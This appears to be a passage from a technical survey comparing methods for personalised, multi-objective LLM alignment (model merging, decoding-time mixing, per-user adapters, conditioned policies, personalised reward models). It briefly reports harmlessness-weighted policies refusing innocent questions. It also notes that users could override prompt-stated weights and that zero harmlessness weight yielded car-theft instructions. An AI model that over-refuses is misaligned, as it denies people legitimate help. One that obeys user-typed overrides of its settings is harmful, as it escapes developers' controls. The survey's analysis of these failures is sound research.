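In Bone Soups, a user who wants a 70/30 split between the two objectives gets the first expert unchanged. A user who cares only about the first objective gets 1.75 times the first expert's parameters minus 0.75 times the second's. Linear mode connectivity does not guarantee that this model will perform well, because it lies outside the range between the two experts. Bone Soups is therefore riskiest for users with extreme preferences.

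Lee and colleagues ran both methods with five random seeds and measured hypervolume, the area of reward combinations that a method's results match or beat. Bone Soups raised it from 8.79 to 9.48 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and from 5.54 to 6.98 for humour and helpfulness. Training took at least 18.78 GPU hours, and it takes longer if the developer has to search for a good mixture. Xie and colleagues searched by training with three mixtures for a fifth of the usual steps. For two experts, that could add as much as 1.2 full runs, or about 11 GPU hours.

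Reward models produced all of these scores, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation. Merging saves much more on training than on serving. Two users with different preference weights need two sets of merged parameters, so a busy service may still have to keep many models in memory. If the developer adds a third objective, Rewarded Soups requires training one new expert, while Bone Soups requires training three, because every expert learns from a mixture of all the rewards.

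### Mixing the experts' predictions

A developer can also keep the experts separate and combine their predictions during text generation. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise each expert's probability for a possible next token to the power of that expert's trade-off weight, then multiply the results. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the models' logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities.

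The closed-form solution for RLHF explains why this should work. If every expert is the best policy for its own reward, with the same reference policy and the same KL weight β, then

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The reference policy appears only once on the right because the weights sum to one. After normalising, this is exactly the target policy of a separate training run on the weighted reward. Merging parameters doesn't guarantee this result, and Shi and colleagues prove that the best policy may be one that merging cannot reach.

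The formula applies to whole responses, though, and a model writes one token at a time. Suppose each expert is equally likely to begin with A or B. After A, they agree on how to continue. After B, there are two possible continuations, and one expert gives 99% probability to the first while the other gives 99% to the second. Applying the formula to whole responses with equal weights produces responses that begin with A 83% of the time, because each continuation of B has only a 1% probability under one of the experts. Sampling from the mixture one token at a time produces A first only half the time, because the first token's probabilities don't reflect the later disagreement.

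The method also assumes that training has found each expert's best policy. Shi and colleagues still obtained 12.8% more reward with it than by merging parameters when they weighted three objectives equally. Separate training runs did better at balancing harmlessness and humour. Xie and colleagues found less of an advantage. Mixing had a hypervolume of 1.08 against 1.06 for Rewarded Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness, but 1.09 against 1.12 on humour and helpfulness.

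Training takes the same amount of computation as for Rewarded Soups, since the experts can be the same models. Serving takes more because every expert has to process every token. Two objectives roughly double the computation per response, and five multiply it by five. But the experts can differ in size and design, provided they divide text into the same tokens, and one set of loaded experts can serve every trade-off.

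### A small adapter for each user

Merging and mixing can only satisfy wishes that the named objectives express. To go beyond them, a developer can train a model on one person's own data and keep the cost down by changing very few parameters. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a matrix $W$ in the original model and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

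If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The developer stores one copy of the original model and one small adapter for each user.

LoRA saves memory and storage, but the full model still has to write and score many responses, which is the main use of compute in RLHF. Lee and colleagues already used LoRA, at rank 64, for all of their runs. The 9.3 GPU hours are therefore the time it takes to train an adapter with RLHF, and a developer can't expect LoRA to reduce that further.

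Adapters take much less computing to train without reinforcement learning. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, timed an earlier method that fine-tunes an adapter on each user's history, such as past reviews or headlines. It took an average of 20.44 seconds per user with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At that rate, a million adapters would take about 5,700 hours of computing, which a large company could easily afford.

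This training teaches the model to imitate what the user did, which may differ from what the user wants to read. Someone who writes two-line product reviews may still want a detailed answer about a mortgage. Choices between responses are more direct evidence of what the user wants to read, and researchers do train adapters on them. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes a personalised form of DPO that requires one new judgement at each update. Its experiments used rank-32 adapters and a machine with four H100 GPUs, so this kind of training is still far beyond the capacity of a user's phone.

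### Generating an adapter from a description

Even 20 seconds per user adds up if the developer wants to update adapters often. Tan and colleagues replace per-user training with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the parameters of another network. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises the user's history, and a search step adds past items relevant to the current request.
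2. An encoder turns this text into a list of numbers.
3. The hypernetwork reads those numbers and produces a complete adapter in one pass.
4. During training, the developer attaches the adapter to the frozen base model, measures how well the model predicts what that user did next, and adjusts the hypernetwork. Repeating this over many users teaches it to produce adapters for people it has never seen.

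Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds, after 27,167 seconds (about seven and a half hours) of training. The table compares accuracy on classification tasks and the average error, in stars, when predicting a user's product ratings. The researchers chose the "unusual" test users for being unlike the training population:

| Method | Accuracy, random users | Accuracy, unusual users | Rating error, random users | Rating error, unusual users |
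|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5% | 53.2% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Adapter trained for each user | 56.8% | 52.8% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Generated adapter | 58.0% | 58.1% | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Generated adapters were better than trained ones at classification, especially for unusual users, but worse at predicting ratings. Their accuracy seems unaffected by how unusual the users are, but the base model was already more accurate for unusual users, so personalisation gained only 4.9 percentage points for them, down from 7.5. Increasing the variety of training users helped much more than increasing their number.

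The claim of one quick adapter per user doesn't fully hold with the search step, because the adapter then depends on the current request and has to be generated again for the next one. Using only the summary avoids this, but it lowered accuracy on unusual users from 58.1% to 56.2%. Once an adapter exists, it slows the model only a little. The base model took 32 milliseconds per test item, compared with 36 with a trained adapter, 40 with a generated one, and 462 with the user's full history in the prompt.

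Google researchers have tested the approach on models small enough for phones. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), Augenstein, Ding and colleagues generated adapters with 0.63 million to 6.2 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each adapter takes up 1.3 to 12.4 MB, so adapters for a million users would fit in 12.4 TB, less than the 1,001 full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would need. A phone has barely enough memory to run the model, so it can't train an adapter, but it can generate one with a hypernetwork and then delete the hypernetwork.

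They scored the output with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with what the user wrote. On Amazon reviews, one of their smaller configurations scored 33.1 without personalisation, 33.3 with an adapter trained for each user and 34.1 with a generated one. The generated adapter improved the score for 77% of users. The score fell to 31.9 when users were given adapters made from someone else's reviews, so the adapters had captured something specific to each user. There was almost no benefit on titles for academic papers.

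The comparison favours the hypernetwork, because each per-user adapter had only eight examples and two training steps. Augenstein and colleagues chose these limits because phone apps often have little data. They expect a generated adapter to serve an "iconoclastic" user poorly, since a hypernetwork can only produce variations on the people it learned from. Tan and colleagues' results support this for ratings but not for classification, where training on the unusual users' own data did slightly worse than no personalisation.

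### Is training per profile infeasible?

Training for separate preference profiles is affordable in some cases. A developer who wants to offer ten or twenty fixed trade-offs on a small model can train a version for each. One who wants a continuous range can merge two or three expert models and accept some loss of quality. Giving every user a personal adapter is also affordable if it only needs to imitate the user's past behaviour.

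Full RLHF on each person's own choices remains impractical for most users because of both the computing and the human time it requires. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for each of a million users, at 9.3 GPU hours each, would occupy about 1,060 GPUs for a year, which some companies could afford. But at 2,000 one-minute comparisons each, those users would also have to spend a total of 33 million hours judging responses. Cheaper chips and smaller adapters don't reduce that time, so progress depends on learning more from each choice.

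It isn't yet clear how much quality people would give up by using merging, mixing or generated adapters instead of a model trained for their preference profile. The studies of these methods measured success with reward models, language-model judges or overlap with past text, none of which shows whether users would notice the difference between a merged model and one trained for their exact preference weights.

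### A break-even calculation

To compare two routes, write $c$ for the cost of training each profile separately. Write $F$ for the one-off cost of the shared alternative and $v$ for what it costs to add a profile. The alternative becomes cheaper once the number of profiles exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{F}{c-v}$$

For Rewarded Soups with two objectives, $F$ is 18.53 GPU hours, $c$ is 9.27 and $v$ is close to zero, so $N^*$ is 2. Merging therefore saves training time from the third profile onwards. With five objectives, it saves time from the sixth profile onwards.

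For generated adapters, $F$ is 27,167 seconds, $c$ is 20.44 seconds and $v$ is 0.57 seconds, so $N^*$ is about 1,370 users. Tan and colleagues give 1,450, which corresponds to ignoring $v$ and dividing $F$ by 18.78 seconds, the time for a faster kind of per-user training. An updated adapter counts as a new one, so a service that refreshes every user's adapter monthly reaches 1,370 adapters in a year with about 114 users. The adapter count starts again whenever the developer changes the base model, because the hypernetwork then needs retraining.

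Training two experts and mixing their predictions, instead of training eleven separate policies, saves nine runs, or about 83 GPU hours, but adds compute to every request. If an ordinary response takes one GPU second, the second expert adds another second, which cancels the saving after about 300,000 requests. A popular service could reach that in a day, so mixing suits experiments and small services better than large ones.

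A developer should also compare each route with a single model that reads the trade-off weights in its prompt. Lee and colleagues trained such a model in 8.95 GPU hours, less than one of the eleven separate runs took.

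## Training one model to follow a stated trade-off

The model that Lee and colleagues trained in 8.95 GPU hours is a conditioned policy, a single model trained to change its behaviour according to a preference profile given as input. Here, the profile is a set of trade-off weights that the user can change between requests.

Most methods of this kind repeat four steps:

1. Pick a prompt and draw a set of weights at random from the training mix of trade-offs.
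2. Give both to the policy and have it write a response.
3. Score the response on every objective and take the weighted sum of the scores.
4. Update the policy so that responses with high totals become more likely when the input contains those weights.

If $p$ is the training mix, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\big[r_w(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

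This differs from ordinary RLHF in that the policy reads $w$ and training averages over many values of it.

Changing the weights on the two objectives can change which response scores higher, as it did with the frank and flattering responses discussed earlier. A policy trained on examples of both outcomes can learn to adjust its responses to the weights. A response that is better on both objectives scores higher whatever the weights are, so training on it doesn't help the policy learn to follow them.

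### Where the weights enter

The simplest way to give the model the weights is to put them in the prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, adding a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the user's request. Their method, MO-ODPO, has the policy write two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted total as preferred, and applies the DPO loss. It draws the weights from a fixed distribution whose shape the developer tunes for each task.

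Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) also use the prompt in *Rewards-in-Context*, but they put target scores in it instead of weights. They score every response in a dataset with each reward model, write the scores into the prompt, and train the language model to imitate the response, so it learns what a response with those scores looks like. No step maximises a weighted sum, and the model trains only on the combinations of scores that occur in the data.

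Few responses in ordinary data score high on several objectives at once. Yang and colleagues therefore prompt the trained model for such responses, score them, and discard those that fall below a threshold on every objective. They then train the model on the rest, together with original examples that pass the same filter.

Users of Rewards-in-Context express their preferences as weights, which the system must convert into target scores. In the version Yang and colleagues prefer, any objective with at least an average share of the weight gets the highest score seen in the data as its target. With two objectives and a 70/30 split, the targets are the maximum on the first and a score 60% of the way up the range on the second. With a 50/50 split, both targets are the maximum, which may be impossible to achieve together.

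Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, build the weights into the model's layers. Their method extends the low-rank adapters described earlier. With $m$ objectives, each adapted matrix becomes

$$W' = W + U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_8,\;s\,w_1,\dots,s\,w_m)\,V^{\top}$$

Each number on the diagonal sets the strength of one learned change to the layer. Eight of these changes have the same strength for every user. Each of the others corresponds to one objective and has a strength proportional to that objective's weight. The scaling factor $s$ is also learned separately for each matrix, because the shared strengths were often between 0.00001 and 0.01 and the unscaled weights would have dominated them. Every fixed scale that Zhong and colleagues tried gave much worse results.

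During training, Panacea draws weights from the whole range but draws more often from the extremes, where one objective has all the weight. This pushes each objective's own change to the layer toward improving that objective.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, puts weights in the prompt like MO-ODPO but adjusts the training mix as it goes:

| Method | What the model receives | How it learns | Training mix |
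|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | Imitates responses labelled with their scores | Scores found in the data, plus new high-scoring responses |
| Panacea | Weights in every adapted layer | Usually maximises the weighted sum | Fixed, with extra draws at the extremes |
| MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | Learns which of two responses has the higher weighted total | Fixed, tuned for each task |
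| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | Maximises the weighted sum | Changes during training |

### Why the training mix matters

A model has one set of parameters and gets a limited amount of training, so an update that helps with one trade-off can harm another. The mix of weights used in training therefore matters. If one model could give the best response for every set of weights, the mix would hardly matter as long as it covered them all.

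MO-ODPO and MAESTRO draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers that are non-negative and sum to one. It has one parameter per objective. When all the parameters equal 1, every combination of weights is equally likely. Larger values concentrate the draws on balanced trade-offs, and smaller values concentrate them on the extremes. For two objectives, the shares are:

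| Training mix | Within 0.1 of an extreme | Between 40/60 and 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% |
| Dirichlet(1, 1), uniform | 20% | 20% |
| Dirichlet(5, 5) | 0.2% | 47% |

BeaverTails, a dataset of questions that often invite harmful answers, has about 30,000 training prompts. In one pass through them, drawing the weights uniformly would train the policy on near-extreme weights about 6,000 times, compared with about 50 times if they were drawn from Dirichlet(5, 5).

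Even when training samples the weights uniformly, extreme weightings become rarer as the number of objectives grows. The chance that some objective gets more than 90% of the weight is 20% with two objectives, 3% with three and 0.05% with five.

Lee and colleagues prove that maximising the average can sacrifice any group of trade-offs that makes up less than half of the mix. Suppose a change to the policy raises the weighted reward by 1 for 90% of draws and lowers it by 1 for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so training favours the change.

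They also tested the three mixes in the table on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Dirichlet(5, 5) was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the policy gave much the same balance whatever weights it received. Drawing more weights near the extremes restored a range of trade-offs for that pair, but none of the three mixes covered it as well as MAESTRO did.

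Gupta and colleagues had found a similar reversal with a different algorithm and language model, PaLM 2. When the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, a mix concentrated on the extremes produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. When the objectives were the overall quality and factual consistency of Reddit post summaries, a mix concentrated on the middle made the policy's responses cluster around a single trade-off. The best parameter for the mix was 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second. A developer with a new pair of objectives therefore can't safely copy the mix that worked for an old pair.

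### How MAESTRO adjusts the mix

MAESTRO starts from a uniform mix and repeats the following loop:

1. Draw eight sets of weights from the current mix and have the policy answer one prompt with each.
2. Score the eight responses on every objective. Convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 that shows how it compares with the others in the batch, and take the weighted sum.
3. Shift the mix towards weights whose responses had low totals.
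4. Draw new weights from the shifted mix for 64 prompts, have the policy answer them, and update it with PPO on the weighted sum of the original scores.

The conversion in step 2 stops an objective with numerically larger scores from controlling the mix. For the third step, write $\alpha_i$ for the Dirichlet parameter of objective $i$, $w_{j,i}$ for the weight on that objective in draw $j$, $R_j$ for the total from step 2 and $\bar R$ for its average. With two objectives, the update is

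$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\,e^{-0.1\,g_i},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\big(R_j-\bar R\big)\big(\ln w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\ln w_i]\big)$$

The last bracket is positive when objective $i$ has an unusually high weight in draw $j$. If such draws tend to have low totals, $g_i$ is negative, so $\alpha_i$ grows and objective $i$ gets more weight in the mix.

To see the size of a step, suppose there are only two draws. Weights of 80/20 lead to a total of 0.3, and weights of 20/80 lead to 0.7. Then $g_1$ is about −0.14 and $g_2$ is about 0.14. The parameters move from 1 and 1 to about 1.014 and 0.986, which raises the average weight on the first objective from 50% to 50.7%. One pass through BeaverTails has around 470 updates, so these small shifts can add up.

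A low total doesn't always mean that the policy needs more training. Equal weights reward two conflicting qualities at once, so the total may be low even if the policy is doing as well as possible. Extreme weights count only one quality and usually produce higher totals, and Lee and colleagues accordingly found that the mix concentrates on compromises. Measuring how far each total falls short of the best attainable one would be more accurate, but it would require a separate training run for each set of weights. With two objectives, the mix also has only two parameters, so it can't concentrate on two separate compromises at once. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic and justify it with experiments.

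### How well it works

Researchers compare these methods by their Pareto fronts. A trade-off is on the Pareto front if no available policy improves one objective without lowering another. To plot the front that a method reaches, Lee and colleagues ran each model with eleven sets of weights, from 0/100 to 100/0, and recorded the average scores. The table gives results on BeaverTails, averaged over five training runs. As in the comparison of merging methods, a larger hypervolume is better. The last two columns give the weighted reward for whichever of the eleven sets of weights the method served worst:

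| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Worst reward, harmless–helpful | Worst reward, humour–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 1.08 |

MAESTRO had the best result in every column, and it took less than half as long to train as either Rewards-in-Context or Panacea. Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without the step that extrapolates beyond its experts, so the full method might do better.

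MAESTRO's front also matched or beat the one from eleven separately trained policies. The separate runs probably did not find the best policies for their weights, since MAESTRO could not have beaten them if they had. Zhong and colleagues reported the same surprising result with Panacea, and suggested that what a model learns about one objective helps it with others.

On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups tied, with hypervolumes of 1.48 and 1.47, though Bone Soups had the better worst-case result across weights. The objectives there were summary quality and faithfulness to the post, which hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues measured conflict by counting how often two reward models ranked pairs of the starting model's responses the same way. Harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on 26% of pairs, humour and helpfulness on 36% to 38%, and the two summary objectives on 44%, close to the 50%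 expected if they were unrelated. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses for all weights, and even separately trained policies differed only slightly. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) also scores a model's responses before training to predict which objectives will conflict. Developers can use such a check to avoid offering users a control that does nothing.

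#### New objectives and new reward models

Lee and colleagues next tested whether the policy had learned to follow weights in general. In a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, they changed only the prompt text, to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. The trained policies covered most of a front on the new pair, with a range four to five times as wide as the untrained base model's given the same prompts.

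This is encouraging, but both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective in the new pair was new. The humour reward also favours short, casual replies over long explanations, and refusals are short too. The policy may therefore have handled the new pair by varying length and detail, as it had learned to do on the first, which would not help with an objective such as formality.

In a further test, reward models not used in training scored the responses that every method had already written. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets, while the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. Rewards-in-Context trains a model to reproduce particular scores from particular reward models, so it probably learned their quirks along with the qualities they measure.

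The new reward models also exposed a fault in one of the old ones. On Anthropic's data, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. BeaverTails gives a fairer comparison because refusing is often the right response to its prompts. None of these tests used human judges.

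#### How far to trust the rankings

The ranking of methods depends on who runs the comparison. In Zhong and colleagues' own experiments with RLHF on a Llama 1 model, Panacea had a hypervolume of 915, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Panacea ranked below Rewarded Soups on both BeaverTails pairs.

Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce MO-ODPO's results. When they trained adapters on LLaMA-2-7B, the model's responses barely changed with the objective weights, even after several passes through the data. Gupta and colleagues had obtained a wide front by training all the parameters of a different model for longer. MO-ODPO trains only on which of two responses has the higher total, so the starting model must already produce responses that differ on both objectives. Lee and colleagues so attribute the failure to their own setting rather than to the method.

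Prompting may not be the best way to give a model the weights either. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, train one adapter per objective and add them together in proportion to the weights. Rewarded Soups also combines separate parts this way, but Karouzos and Aletras train all the adapters together, on responses that the combined model writes. They start with equal weights and gradually allow more extreme ones.

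On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved their model's average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points, but moved a prompt-conditioned model's score by only 0.30. Raising an objective's weight by a tenth lowered that objective's score in one of twenty steps for their model, compared with five of twenty for the prompt-conditioned model. Varying only the adapters or only the reward weights during training produced a narrower range. Their comparison didn't include MAESTRO, so it is unclear whether a better training mix would close the gap. Prompting has a practical advantage because users with different weights can share the same parameters.

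### Why weighted sums miss some trade-offs

Suppose a model can behave in one of three ways, with these average scores:

| Behaviour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: always answers in full | 10 | 0 |
| B: always refuses | 0 | 10 |
| C: gives a careful partial answer | 4 | 4 |

A scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on the other objective, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. None of them beats another on both objectives, so a user could reasonably want C. But with a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on the other objective, A's total is $10w$, B's is $10(1-w)$ and C's is 4. A or B always has a total of at least 5, so no weights give C the highest total.

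A graph of harmlessness against helpfulness shows why. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the total means sliding the line outwards until it touches the last available point. With the right weights, the line can end at any point where the front bulges outwards. But C lies in a dent, below the straight line from A to B, so whatever the weights, the sliding line reaches A or B last.

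If C scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie outside that line and win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The control would still be uneven, because A would win for every weight above 0.6. A user who raised the helpfulness weight from 59% to 61% would go from C to A, but raising it from 70% to 90% would change nothing.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the dents disappear if the model can choose at random between behaviours. Using A and B half the time each gives an average of 5 on both objectives, which beats C's 4. If only average scores matter, then, a weighted sum misses none of the best trade-offs. But a user who wants a careful partial answer would get a full answer half the time and a refusal the other half.

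Panacea can also use a different rule, called Tchebycheff aggregation, which looks at the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\max_i\; w_i\big(z_i-r_i(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $z_i$ is the best possible score on objective $i$, and the formula leaves out the KL penalty. Suppose each behaviour's scores are the same on every response, the best possible score is 10 on both objectives, and the weights are equal. A and B each have a largest weighted shortfall of 5 and C has 3, so the rule picks C. Because the rule applies to each response separately, alternating between A and B still gives 5. But developers rarely know the best possible score from a reward model, and Zhong and colleagues found the rule less suitable for RLHF than for DPO.

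### What the weights can't express

A user can only adjust objectives that the developer named before training, and each objective means whatever its reward model measures. In MAESTRO, a classifier scores humour, and the prompt describes it as keeping the reply brief and casual, with quick questions or playful asides. Someone who wants a long, thorough and funny explanation can't ask for it by raising the weight on humour.

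The effect of the weights also depends on the scales of the reward models. If a developer multiplied every harmlessness score by three, a 50/50 setting would behave like the old 25/75. Gupta and colleagues rescale each reward to roughly 0 to 1 before adding them, and Karouzos and Aletras standardise each reward across the responses to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues use the original scores when they update the policy. A user can't know what "70% helpful" means without trying it, and few people could say in advance which percentages they want. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that stating weights can guide a model's behaviour but not guarantee it.

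The tests are small compared with what a deployed assistant would need. Lee and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and at most three objectives. Karouzos and Aletras went up to 27 billion parameters but used two objectives at a time. Zhong and colleagues trained one model on ten objectives, including formality, creativity and sycophancy, but did so by having it imitate sample responses in each style. They measured how well it predicted such responses, which is weak evidence of how it would balance ten reward models.

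All of these methods also allow harmlessness to be given a weight of zero. Zhong and colleagues asked their model how cars get stolen. It refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness, and described ways to steal a car when all the weight was on helpfulness. They argue that chemists need fewer restrictions than children, but a chemist's expertise doesn't protect other people from a dangerous answer.

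A developer who wants harmlessness to be a fixed limit, as Kazeev and Phan propose for accuracy and lawfulness, has to enforce it outside the weighted sum. Setting a minimum weight isn't enough, because a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss of harmlessness whenever harmlessness has less than 100% of the weight. Prompt-conditioned models also take their weights as ordinary text, so a user could try to override the official setting by typing a different one, unless the developer trains the model to ignore weights in user messages.

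## Learning a new user's preferences from a few examples

Someone has to state the trade-off weights for a steerable model, but most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. A personalised reward model estimates a person's preference profile from such choices. All users share most of its parameters, and only a few are specific to each user.

The score of a response is $r_\theta(x,y;z_u)$, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters shared by all users and $z_u$ is the set specific to user $u$. Training fits $\theta$ and every $z_u$ together, using choices from many people, with each choice linked to the person who made it. For a new user, the developer keeps $\theta$ fixed and estimates only the new $z$. Because $z$ may have only eight parameters, while $\theta$ may have half a billion, a few choices can be enough for a useful estimate.

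### Four ways to represent a user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user an embedding, a block of numbers that the language model reads before the prompt as if it were a few extra words. Their method, P-RLHF, adds a personal offset to a generic embedding, $e_u=e_0+o_u$, and uses every comparison twice:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(m_u)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m_0)\big]$$

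Here $m_u$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss when the model is given the user's embedding, and $m_0$ is the same quantity when it is given the generic embedding $e_0$. The second term makes $e_0$ capture what people have in common. An unseen user gets $e_0$, so the model treats them much as a model trained with ordinary DPO would. They can add a written self-description, but their choices have no effect until the developer fits an offset for them. P-RLHF trains the policy directly, but the same two-term loss works for a reward model.

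In one test, Li and colleagues took ten annotators of Reddit summaries and relabelled the data so that three always preferred the shorter summary and seven the longer. The trained model extrapolated from the three annotators' preference for shorter summaries and wrote nothing at all for them. Li and colleagues count this as correct because a reward that always favours shorter text is highest at zero length, but a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary.

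Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. It adapts to a new user without further training. An encoder network takes the person's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable, a short list of numbers that represents their preferences. The reward model then uses those numbers to score responses.

PAL, from Chen and colleagues, places users and responses in the same space and scores a response by how close it is to the user's ideal point. Each ideal point is a mixture of a few shared prototypes, so PAL only has to learn the mixing proportions for a new user. *P-GenRM* (2026) also uses prototypes, which it finds by clustering existing users' preferences.

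LoRe and PReF use weighted basis rewards. A shared network gives each response several scores, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_j \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

This looks like the weighted sum in a steerable model, except that nobody names the objectives in advance. Training finds the scores $\phi_j$ that best explain people's choices. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, while PReF allows negative weights.

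PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, finds its starting point by arranging the data in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, then extracting the main patterns. That works only if several people judge the same pairs, which is rare in preference datasets. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people each judged the same 600 pairs of app screens, which took them two and a half to four hours. Shenfeld and colleagues instead had language models play the users in most of their experiments. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each method's responses to the original model's, for simulated new users:

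| Choices from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL did as well as PReF with five choices but gained nothing from the second ten.

### Narrowing down two weights

Suppose a reward model has two bases, concision and warmth. A new user puts weight $w$ on concision and $1-w$ on warmth, and the developer asks three questions:

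| How A differs from B | A has the higher reward if | The user picks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points more concise, 4 points less warm | $w$ is above 0.5 | A |
| 2 points more concise, 6 points less warm | $w$ is above 0.75 | B |
| 3 points more concise, 5 points less warm | $w$ is above 0.625 | A |

If the user never made a mistake, $w$ would have to lie between 0.625 and 0.75. The Bradley–Terry model assumes people sometimes do, so the answers only make some weights more plausible than others. The probability of these three answers is 0.3% if $w$ is 0.2, 12% if it is 0.5, 32% if it is 0.7 and 20% if it is 0.9, and the best estimate of $w$ is about 0.73. The answers nearly rule out a user who cares mostly about warmth but barely separate 0.7 from 0.9. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) therefore infers a distribution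 over a new user's weights before choosing values for them.

PReF asks the user to compare the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. If one response were both more concise and warmer than the other, the user's choice would reveal little, because almost everyone would pick that response however much they value each quality. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers did as well as more than 40 answers to random questions.

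Suppose the user mainly wants answers that cite sources, which neither basis measures. When two answers are equally concise and equally warm, the model predicts an even split, and no number of further choices will change that. The problem gets worse if citing sources makes answers longer. Say the sourced answer is always 2 points less concise and equally warm, and the user always picks it. The best fit under LoRe's rules is $w=0$, so the user gets very warm answers. Under PReF's rules, concision gets a negative weight, so the user gets long answers. Either way, the answers may not cite any sources, and more comparisons like these make the wrong weights look more certain.

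Adding bases helps if some training users wanted sources, but the system then needs more choices from each new user to estimate the extra weights. With 40 choices per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six bases. Another approach is to let users correct what the system infers. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants made 20 choices, saw what the system inferred from each one, and could accept, adjust or remove each inference. This would let a user correct the mistake about length, but not ask for sources if no dimension covered them. Developers can detect such gaps by looking for users who make the same choices when asked again but whose choices the model predicts badly.

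### What linking choices to a person adds

All four designs depend on knowing which choices came from the same person. This link also matters to a developer who wants one policy for everyone. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that anonymous choices can't identify the policy with the highest average reward across types of user, even when people choose noisily.

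Two choices from each person allow a partial correction. Let $\Delta_u$ be how much more user $u$ values A than B, $\bar\Delta$ its average, and $p_u=\sigma(\Delta_u)$ the chance that the user picks A. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_u[p_u]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u],\qquad \mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_u[p_u]}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

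Ordinary reward modelling and DPO in effect keep only the first term. Suppose half the users pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time. The true average gap is 0.67. A single reward model fits the overall share of 60% and gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With linked choices, the developer can also estimate how often one person would pick A twice, here 45%. Subtracting 0.6² leaves a variance of 0.09, and solving the equation gives a gap of 0.70, much closer to the true 0.67. A model trained on pairs of different questions can estimate the 45%, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

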